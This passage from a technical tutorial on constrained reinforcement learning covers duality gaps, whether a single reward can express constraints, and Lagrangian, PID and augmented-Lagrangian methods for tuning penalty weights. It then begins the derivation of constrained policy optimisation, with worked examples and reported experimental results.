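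Both tasks are small, but the cause is general. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and subtracting a penalty from the reward still leaves an ordinary MDP. If every optimal policy of a CMDP is random, a penalty can at best make such a policy tie with a deterministic one that is not optimal for the CMDP. How much this matters in practice depends on the task. The two-state task allows only two deterministic choices, always or never, but a large task may have many deterministic policies with slightly different costs, and a carefully chosen weight may pick one whose cost is close to the limit.

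### Why the right weight gives the value but not the policy

There is a theorem that seems to contradict these examples. It concerns the *Lagrangian*, which adds the limit to the penalised objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian differs from the penalised objective only by the constant $\lambda d$, so the same policies maximise both. $D(\lambda)$ denotes the Lagrangian's maximum over all policies. A feasible policy has $J_C(\pi)\le d$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return for every weight $\lambda$. The *dual problem* is to find the weight that minimises this bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return.

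In the two-state task, $D(\lambda)=1-0.6\lambda$ for weights up to 1, where the agent always goes, and $D(\lambda)=0.2+0.2\lambda$ for weights above 1, where it never goes. The minimum, at $\lambda=1$, is 0.4, which equals the return of the best feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in CMDPs generally.

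The proof considers how the best feasible return changes with the limit. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so if we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, the result belongs to a third policy. Its return and expected cost are the averages of the first two policies' returns and costs, so it is feasible for the average of the two limits. The best return, plotted against the limit, therefore never lies below a line segment joining two of its points, which means the curve is concave. At any interior limit, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never falls below it. The slope of that line is the optimal weight, which measures how much return a slightly looser limit would bring.

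The same picture shows why the weight may not identify the policy. In the two-state task the best return is $0.2+d$ for limits between 0 and 0.8, a straight line of slope 1, so a weight of 1 is right for every limit in that range. The agent cannot infer from the weight which limit the designer had in mind. The limit appears in the Lagrangian only as a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state formally that the optimal policies of the CMDP are always among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal weight, but other policies may be there too. Solving the penalised problem is guaranteed to solve the constrained one only if the maximiser is unique.

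The same four researchers wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers. In the first, they describe the constrained and penalised problems as essentially equivalent, because both give the same trade-offs between return and cost. In the second, they state that the problems are not equivalent. Both statements are defensible, since the first is about values and the second is about policies, but the second matters more to a designer, who needs a policy.

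The theorem also rests on three assumptions. First, rewards and costs must be bounded. Second, at least one policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). This rules out constraints such as "never enter this area", which set a limit of zero on a non-negative cost, because no expected cost can be below zero. Finite problems do not need this condition, because they can be written as linear programs, which have no duality gap whenever they have an optimal solution. Third, the agent must be able to use any stationary policy, including random ones.

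A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if it comes close. Suppose that for every policy the network can match the action probabilities in each state to within a total error of $\varepsilon$. With one cost, the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$(B_r+\lambda_\varepsilon B_c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the size of the reward and the cost, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal weight for a slightly tighter limit. They tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly at each weight, the gap effectively vanished. When they made the policy coarser, by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share the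 same action probabilities, the gap grew, and with the coarsest version the agent could not learn the task. They admit that common networks fall short of the assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution. A robot with such a policy cannot, for instance, turn sharply left a quarter of the time and sharply right otherwise.

### When the gap reopens

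Outside reinforcement learning, the best solution to a constrained problem may not even tie for the minimum of the penalised objective. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, which has the solution $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. The penalised objective $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$ is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends: either $\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, or 0, which satisfies it but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. At $\lambda=1$ the two ends tie, and the correct solution gives a higher penalised objective than either.

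CMDPs avoid this when the transition probabilities are fixed, but not necessarily when they are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the return and the constraint are each evaluated under their own worst-case transition probabilities from a given set. In its example, an agent earns 1 for each step in a home state but must also make a minimum discounted number of visits to a second state. One action keeps the agent at home, and the other moves it to the second state with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.75 for the return, because the agent spends less time at home, and 0.25 for the visits. The averaging argument fails because no single choice of transition probabilities, and so no single occupancy measure, gives both worst-case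 values.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 with a discount factor of 0.5 and a required visit total of 1. That figure cannot be right, because no policy in their example can guarantee a total above 2/9, so no policy meets the requirement. Their formulas do give a gap for requirements that the agent can meet. If the required total is 0.1, the best guaranteed return is about 1.727, while the lowest bound that any weight gives is about 1.755. At the weight that gives this bound, the agent does best by always staying at home or by always taking the uncertain action, and the correct policy scores below both. This small gap disappears if the agent may pick one of these two policies at random before each run and keep to it. Ma and colleagues add that a gap does not by itself prevent methods that adjust the weight from converging.

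### Can one reward express every goal?

Some researchers would object that these examples only show a badly designed reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, a designer who thinks they need a constraint has not yet found the right reward.

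Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

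- *Completeness*: any two options can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Adding the same event to the start of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. This factor serves as the event's discount factor.

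A limit on expected cost can violate independence. In a simplified version of Bowling and colleagues' example, a risky run earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, a cautious run earns 0 and has a safety score of +1, and the average safety score may not be negative. Option A is an even gamble between the two kinds of run, and option B is always risky. A is better because B breaks the constraint. If half the runs in each option are replaced with cautious ones, A becomes one-quarter risky and earns 0.25, while B becomes half risky, just meets the constraint, and earns 0.5. B is now better, even though both options changed in the same way. Continuity can also fail. Bowling and colleagues' own example of this wrongly treats a cautious run as infeasible, but a run that earns 0 and has a safety score of −1 works instead. The original option A only just meets the constraint, so adding even a tiny chance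 of such a run makes it infeasible, and no gamble between the two is exactly as good as a cautious run.

A defender of the hypothesis can use this result as an argument against expected-cost limits. Independence fails because the limit applies to an average, so enough cautious runs can offset a risky one, which is also what critics of these limits object to. A budget that must hold in every run avoids this problem, since adding safe runs to a policy never makes up for one that exceeds the budget. Whether to give up the independence axiom or the expected-cost constraint therefore depends on the harm in question. For energy use or delay, independence is too strict a demand on the designer's preferences.

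In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a constraint does. Their ordering ranks infeasible policies by how close they come to the threshold, and feasible ones by their return. They prove that no reward on the same states and actions reproduces this ordering unless every policy satisfies the constraint, none does, or the original reward and the constrained signal rank policies identically. The result depends on requiring the whole ordering. Some reward always makes a given deterministic policy optimal, but writing it down may require already knowing the policy. Skalse and Abate require the whole ordering because training on a complex task rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies that training does produce.

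*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* rejects the hypothesis for problems with constraints but supports much of the research that the hypothesis inspired. Algorithms for a single reward remain useful inside constrained methods, which can run them repeatedly while changing the weights.

### Checking a requirement, or weighing a preference

The claim that constraints are easier to audit has more to do with institutions than with mathematics. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. A model trained with a penalty may still produce a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, and nobody has to disclose this. A developer who lowers the penalty's weight has relaxed the requirement, but the change looks like any other adjustment of training settings, whereas relaxing a constraint means changing the number that states the requirement.

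A team can train with a penalty and still publish a limit that the finished model must meet. Testing against that limit would provide most of the accountability, whatever the training method. A developer can also manipulate a stated limit by redefining the cost or reporting an average that hides a few terrible runs. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it in use. The auditing argument therefore supports stating limits more than it supports any particular training method.

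The case for constraints applies only to requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often better for a quantity that should be discouraged but has no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. Passenger comfort in a self-driving car is a plausible example. With a limit on jerky braking, a ride just below the limit would pass and one just above it would fail, though no passenger could tell them apart. The limit would also provide no incentive for gentler braking once the car was within it. A penalty rewards every improvement, and a designer who knows roughly how much time a smoother ride is worth can use that as the weight.

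Some researchers want an incentive to stay clear of the limit for safety costs, too. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most constrained methods for penalising the agent only after a violation, and proposes a penalty that starts earlier. It also warns that if the incentive is too strong, the agent avoids risk and never reaches its goal.

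### Very large penalties

If crossing a line is unacceptable, a designer might make the penalty very large. Some theory supports this. The bound by Jiang and colleagues on runs that exceed a budget falls in proportion to the penalty's weight. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that receive a bonus for varied behaviour. As the penalty grows, the value of actions that lead to unavoidable failure falls without limit, while the value of actions that keep a safe future open does not. A large enough penalty therefore makes the dangerous actions as rare as the designer likes, though the bonus for varied behaviour generally keeps their probability above zero.

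How well a large weight works also depends on what it multiplies. *CSPO* (2026) describes methods that penalise only the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. In the two-state task, such an agent would maximise

$$0.2+0.8q-\rho\,\max(0,\;0.8q-0.2).$$

For any $\rho$ above 1, the maximum is at $q=0.25$, the correct policy. The sharp corner at the limit produces this maximum, which no weight on the cost itself could do. If the excess is squared instead, the corner disappears and the agent overshoots the limit by $1/(2\rho)$, which is 0.1 at a weight of 5 and 0.01 at a weight of 50. Only an infinite weight would remove the error. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism because these penalties keep the limit in the problem. They also differ from ordinary fixed penalties because the designer can't write them as a reward for single steps. They depend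 on the expected cost of the whole policy, which the algorithm has to estimate.

In practice, large weights interfere with learning. The agent improves its policy using noisy estimates of how each change would affect the objective. Multiplying the cost by 100 also multiplies its noise by 100, which can obscure the much smaller signal from the reward. *CSPO* notes that large weights can increase the variance of these estimates and make policies overly cautious.

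The ants trained with a weight of 5 seem to have had this kind of problem. They earned no reward, but they could have done better under the penalty, because an ant can collect some reward by running up and down inside its strip with little or no penalty. A strict exchange rate between reward and cost therefore does not fully explain their result. An untrained ant probably stumbles out of the strip long before it learns to run, so it first learns from a heavy penalty to keep still. After that, it collects no data from which it could learn anything else.

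Even when a constraint replaces the penalty, an improvement in safety can undo progress on the task if reward and safety favour opposite changes to the policy. *FAITH* (2026) points out that methods with an adjustable weight also combine the two in a single policy update.

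## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, learn the penalty weight along with the policy. The designer sets a limit $d$, and the algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this as perhaps the most commonly used approach to constrained reinforcement learning. It requires very little change to an ordinary learning algorithm.

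### The update rule

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalised objective $J(\pi)-\lambda_k J_C(\pi)$. Call the result $\pi_k$.
2. Run $\pi_k$ and estimate its expected cost from the recorded runs.
3. Adjust the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The number $\eta$ is the *dual step size*. The maximum keeps the weight from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

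The rule follows from the dual problem, which is to find the weight that gives the lowest upper bound $D(\lambda)$ on the best feasible return. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for the weight $\lambda_k$, the slope of $D$ at that weight is $d-J_C(\pi_k)$, so the third step moves the weight downhill on $D$. The designer no longer has to guess the weight but must choose its starting value and a step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, warns that large values of either can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to constraint violations.

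### A weight that never settles

In the two-state task, going right from the left state earns 1, and the limit of 0.2 allows the agent to go right a quarter of the time. The correct weight is 1, where all policies tie. Suppose the weight starts at 0.05, the step size is 0.5, and the agent finds the best policy for the current weight in every round. When the agent always goes right, its expected cost is 0.8 and the weight rises by $0.5\times(0.8-0.2)=0.3$. When it never goes right, the weight falls by $0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

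| Round | Weight | From the left, the agent | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | goes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | goes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | goes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | goes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | stays | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.15 | stays | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.05 | stays | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.95 | goes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.25 | stays | 0 | 0.2 |

From round 5 onwards, the same four weights repeat. The agent goes in one round out of four, so over a full cycle its average cost is 0.2 and its average return is 0.4, matching the best feasible policy. But the agent never uses that policy. It switches between the two unsatisfactory policies that a search over fixed weights would find. A smaller step size would keep the weight closer to 1, but the agent would still switch between always going and never going.

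The average comes out right because the weight is a running total of past excesses. Adding up the updates over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

As long as the weight stays bounded, the average excess has to shrink. Here the weight never goes above 1.25, so the average excess after $K$ rounds is at most $2.4/K$, which is 0.6 after four rounds and 0.024 after a hundred. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent keeps updating the weight as it acts, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They stress that stopping the process at some round does not guarantee a policy that is close to optimal.

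A robot that learns this way in the real world would therefore run some policies that far exceed the limit. Even if training happens in a simulator, the designer has to decide which policy to deploy.

In real training, the policy lags behind the weight because a neural network moves towards the best policy for each new weight in small steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this delay with their monitoring robot, which has to divide its time between two regions and a base. In a training run of 400,000 short trials, the weight for the first region passed 1 after about 382,000 trials, but the policy only switched at about 390,000. The weight kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

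Solving for the weight exactly, instead of moving it in steps, would make the switching more extreme. For a fixed policy, the weight that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this happens even when the cost estimates are perfect, and adds a quadratic term that makes the weight respond smoothly.

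### Deploying the average

One way to use the result about averages is to store every policy and pick one at random before each run. In the two-state task, this reproduces the correct 25 per cent. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls such mixtures impractical because they require keeping all the intermediate policies in memory, yet most convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to them. Averaging the networks' parameters instead does not work in general, because the averaged network may not behave like the average of the policies.

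In another approach, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the current weights to the policy as part of its state, train it to act well for any weights, and continue to update the weights after deployment. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The method suits a monitoring task, where a robot that has neglected a region can make up the time later. It would not suit a limit on collisions, because the agent would still alternate between careful and careless behaviour.

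### Limits on the worst runs

Before deep networks became standard in this field, Chow and colleagues used the same scheme to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst runs. Their policies used fixed features of the state. The formula for CVaR contains an extra number $\nu$, which the algorithm must learn along with the policy and the penalty weight. It raises $\nu$ if more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the sampled runs cost more than $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do, so that $\nu$ approaches the value at risk. It changes the policy more slowly than $\nu$, and the weight most slowly. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, provided that the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and some policy keeps CVaR strictly below the limit.

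In one experiment, a buyer has to purchase an item within 20 steps. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting adds a small cost. The constraint capped the mean cost of the worst 5 per cent of runs (the worst-case mean) at 3. Without the constraint, the learned policy had an average cost of 1.18 and a worst-case mean of 4.46. With it, the worst-case mean fell to 2.00, far below the cap, but the average cost rose by about 70 per cent, also to 2.00. A second version, which updated the policy at every step, reached a worst-case mean of 2.21 at an average cost of 1.34. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused slack to local optima and report the same problem in other experiments.

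A test on simulated web advertising came closer to its target. The constraint required the 5 per cent of users with the fewest clicks to average at least 0.12 clicks. The constrained policy reached 0.126, compared with 0.037 without the constraint, while the average over all users fell from 0.40 to 0.29. The method needs a great deal of data. Chow and colleagues set the number of sampled runs at 500,000 for the buyer and a million for the advertisements.

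### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Deep methods usually train a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, which makes learning faster and less noisy. A standard critic can learn discounted sums, but not every constraint has that form. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) therefore uses two measures of cost. The policy and the critic learn from the discounted penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ using the constrained quantity itself, such as average motor torque or the probability of a crash, measured on complete runs. The critic learns fastest, followed by the policy and then the weight.

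Tessler and colleagues prove that their method, RCPO, converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the real constraint. Their example is a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque minimises both the discounted cost and the average torque, so a policy that keeps reducing its cost will end up within the limit unless it gets stuck at another local minimum. They acknowledge that the method may settle on a policy that breaks the limit if the condition fails. The theorem also does not guarantee that the final policy earns the most reward possible.

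The proof assumes that the policy has time to adapt fully to each weight. The standard argument, as Chow and colleagues set it out, also requires the adapted policy to change smoothly with the weight. The two-state task meets the condition on local minima, since never going is the only minimum of its cost and is feasible. But the adapted policy jumps from always going to never going when the weight passes 1, so the argument does not cover this task. Stooke and colleagues object to changing the weight slowly because the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

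Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a small grid, where a rover had to reach its goal without hitting rocks and shorter routes were more dangerous. With crash limits of 1 and 50 per cent, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without the discounted penalty. They then trained six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25 per cent, and compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The last column below gives the best reward among the fixed weights that met the limit.

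| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Best fixed weight within the limit: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 3364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1138.5 | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none met the limit |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 1012.2 |

RCPO kept three of the six robots within the limit and the other three only slightly above it, without anyone choosing a weight for each robot. The comparison favours RCPO because the fixed weights are so far apart, and a value between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have suited the half-cheetah. RCPO failed most clearly on the walker. With no penalty, the walker used 24.6 per cent torque, which already met the limit, and its reward was more than five times as high as with RCPO.

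### Overshoot as a control problem

Stooke and colleagues treat the weight like the throttle in a cruise control, with the cost as the quantity to regulate and the limit as the target. The ordinary update is then *integral control*, because the weight depends on the accumulated excess. This explains the overshoot, since the weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to it. By then the weight is too high, so the cost continues to fall. The weight then drops for as long as the cost stays below the limit, and ends up too low. In plots of training, the weight lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

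Engineers usually add two more terms to an integral controller, which gives a *PID controller*. With $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess, Stooke and colleagues set

$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, raises the weight while the cost is increasing, even below the limit, and has no effect when the cost decreases. The integral term remains necessary because the other two are zero when the cost stays at the limit, where the agent may still need a penalty to keep the cost from rising.

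The two-state task shows why the proportional term helps. Suppose the agent now changes its probability $q$ of going by small gradient steps, instead of jumping to the best policy. Stooke and colleagues' equation for the learning process, applied to this task with very small steps, becomes

$$\ddot q+0.64\,\beta\,\dot q+0.64\,\alpha\,(q-0.25)=0,$$

where $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ are the speed and acceleration of $q$ during training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the integral and proportional terms. A mass on a spring obeys the same equation. The last term pulls $q$ towards 0.25, and the middle term acts as friction. Without proportional control there is no friction, so $q$ swings around 0.25 indefinitely. With it, the swings die away and the agent settles on the best feasible policy, which no fixed weight could single out. In other tasks the curvature of the return and the cost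 may provide some friction of its own.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The ordinary update caused oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most tasks. For a four-legged robot pressing buttons, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ to an integral term with $K_I=0.01$ damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the total excess cost during training for every integral strength below 0.1.

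Raising the integral strength also suppressed the oscillations, but it reduced the reward. At $K_I=0.1$ the weight swung so sharply between extremes that the agent could rarely optimize for its task. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. When the researchers relaxed the limit mid-training, the derivative term also made the cost rise more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

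The right strengths, like the right fixed weight, depend on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues compensate by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this correction, learning was almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In an appendix to *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues report no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID control had a lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1 per cent of runs exceeded a cost of 83, against 64 for the Lagrangian method. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) found that PID control almost eliminated oscillation in its test but settled on a policy far from the best.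 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the approach with a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances, and whose form includes PID control as a special case.

### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian

A controller with only proportional and integral terms (PI control) turns out to be closely related to a much older technique. The *augmented Lagrangian* method, which dates from 1969, adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian:

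$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)-\frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_C(\pi)-d)^2.$$

In the two-state task at $\lambda=1$, the first two terms add up to 0.4 for every policy, which is why the correct weight alone could not single one out. The squared term breaks the tie in favour of $q=0.25$, and the multiplier corrects the overshoot that a squared penalty alone would leave. The version for upper limits stops pushing the cost down once a policy is well inside the limit.

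Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, show that the two techniques are equivalent. The reason is visible in the gradient, which tells the agent how to change its policy:

$$\nabla J-\big[\lambda+\rho\,(J_C-d)\big]\nabla J_C.$$

The agent learns as if the weight were the expression in square brackets. That expression is the sum of $\lambda$, the accumulated excess, and a term proportional to the current excess, so this is PI control with $K_P=\rho$. If a constraint requires an exact value, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies from suitably matched starting points. If it sets an upper limit, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the floor of zero at different moments. Under standard conditions, both are still locally stable at the same solutions.

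Decades of theory therefore apply to PI control. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, with a large enough proportional term and small enough steps, it converges to any well-behaved local solution from a starting point nearby. The ordinary Lagrangian method can fail to converge to some of these solutions. A strong enough proportional term removes oscillation near the solution, but a very large one makes the problem badly conditioned, which can slow learning. Nobody knows the right strength in advance, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using existing schedules for the augmented Lagrangian, such as increasing $\rho$ whenever violations fail to shrink fast enough.

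The equivalence holds only if the agent takes a single gradient step between updates of the weight. With several steps, the proportional part stays fixed after the first one, and the agent goes back to optimising the ordinary Lagrangian. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. They also say their theory explains Stooke and colleagues' results, but it applies only loosely, because those experiments took eight gradient steps per update and smoothed the proportional term over many rounds. The theory does not cover the derivative term or guarantee that policies are safe during training.

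Oscillation remains an active problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is widely recognised even with a single weight, and is worse when a network learns a separate weight for every state. Such a network can penalise safe states near hazards, or lose penalties that are still needed. The paper's remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which is also used in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) to seek guarantees for the final policy rather than for an average. *ReLOAD* (2023) obtains such a guarantee with a related technique that corrects each update using the previous one. In its experiments, an agent trained from the start with the optimal weight performed worse than one whose weight and policy converged together.

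## Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to prevent the agent from exceeding the limit. Before each update, CPO predicts the expected cost and return of nearby policies, then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to stay within the limit. It solves for the penalty weight from scratch at each update.

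### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Ideally, each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ would solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $D$ measures how much two policies differ. The second condition keeps the step small, because one bad update can ruin a neural network's performance.

The agent cannot measure $J_C(\pi)$ directly, because all the recorded runs come from $\pi_k$. A policy that turns the ant slightly further outwards at every step takes it to places it rarely visited before, so the recordings contain little about the costs there. One could reweight whole runs, giving more weight to those the new policy is more likely to produce, but each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the new policy makes every action in a 500-step run 5 per cent more likely, that run's weight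 is $1.05^{500}$, or about 40 billion, and it dominates the estimate.

Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity instead. Write $x_\pi(s)=\sum_a x_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$. For any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The change in expected cost is the sum of the old policy's cost advantages along the new policy's runs. Old runs are enough to estimate the advantages, but the average is over states that the new policy visits. CPO replaces these with the states that the old policy visited:

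$$\hat J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

This prediction is the *surrogate* cost. The algorithm estimates it by multiplying each recorded advantage by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$, so it only has to reweight single actions. It predicts the return in the same way.

A two-step example shows how the surrogate can underestimate cost. An agent starts in the middle of a narrow strip and moves outwards with probability $p$ at each step. If it moves outwards twice, it leaves the strip and incurs a cost of 1, so its expected cost is $p^2$. Suppose the old policy has $p=0.1$. The surrogate for a new probability $p'$ is then $0.2p'-0.01$. This gives 0.03 for $p'=0.2$, where the true cost is 0.04, and 0.09 for $p'=0.5$, where the true cost is 0.25. The surrogate accounts for the agent reaching the edge more often, and for it stepping over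 the edge more often once there, but not for the combined effect of the two changes. The error is exactly $(p'-p)^2$, which is negligible only when the change in policy is small.

### How wrong the prediction can be

Two inequalities bound the error in general. First, the surrogate goes wrong only because the two policies visit states in different proportions. Its error is therefore at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|x_{\pi'}(s)-x_\pi(s)\big|,\qquad \varepsilon_C=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|.$$

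Here $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

Second, the proportions cannot differ much if the policies usually choose the same actions. The *total variation* $D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|$ measures their disagreement in one state. Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_s\big|x_{\pi'}(s)-x_\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

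The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single different action can change the rest of the run. Together the two inequalities give

$$\big|J_C(\pi')-\hat J_C(\pi')\big|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The new bound uses the average disagreement between the old and new policies over the states the old policy visits, which an agent can estimate from recorded runs. Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the largest disagreement in any state, which an agent cannot measure in states it has never visited.

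Algorithms usually measure disagreement by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero when the policies agree. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. If the average divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

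### From the bound to a trust region

An algorithm could add this worst-case error to the predicted cost and require the sum to stay within the limit:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\le d,\qquad \beta=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the method also subtracted the worst-case error from the predicted return, no update would break the cost limit or reduce the return. A solution would always exist, since keeping the old policy makes both corrections zero.

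The steps would be tiny, however. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 700. An agent one unit below its cost limit could then change its policy by a divergence of only about two millionths, unless the change also lowered the predicted cost. Achiam and colleagues allowed a divergence of 0.01 in their experiments, about 5,000 times as much.

CPO therefore drops the correction and sets a fixed maximum for the divergence:

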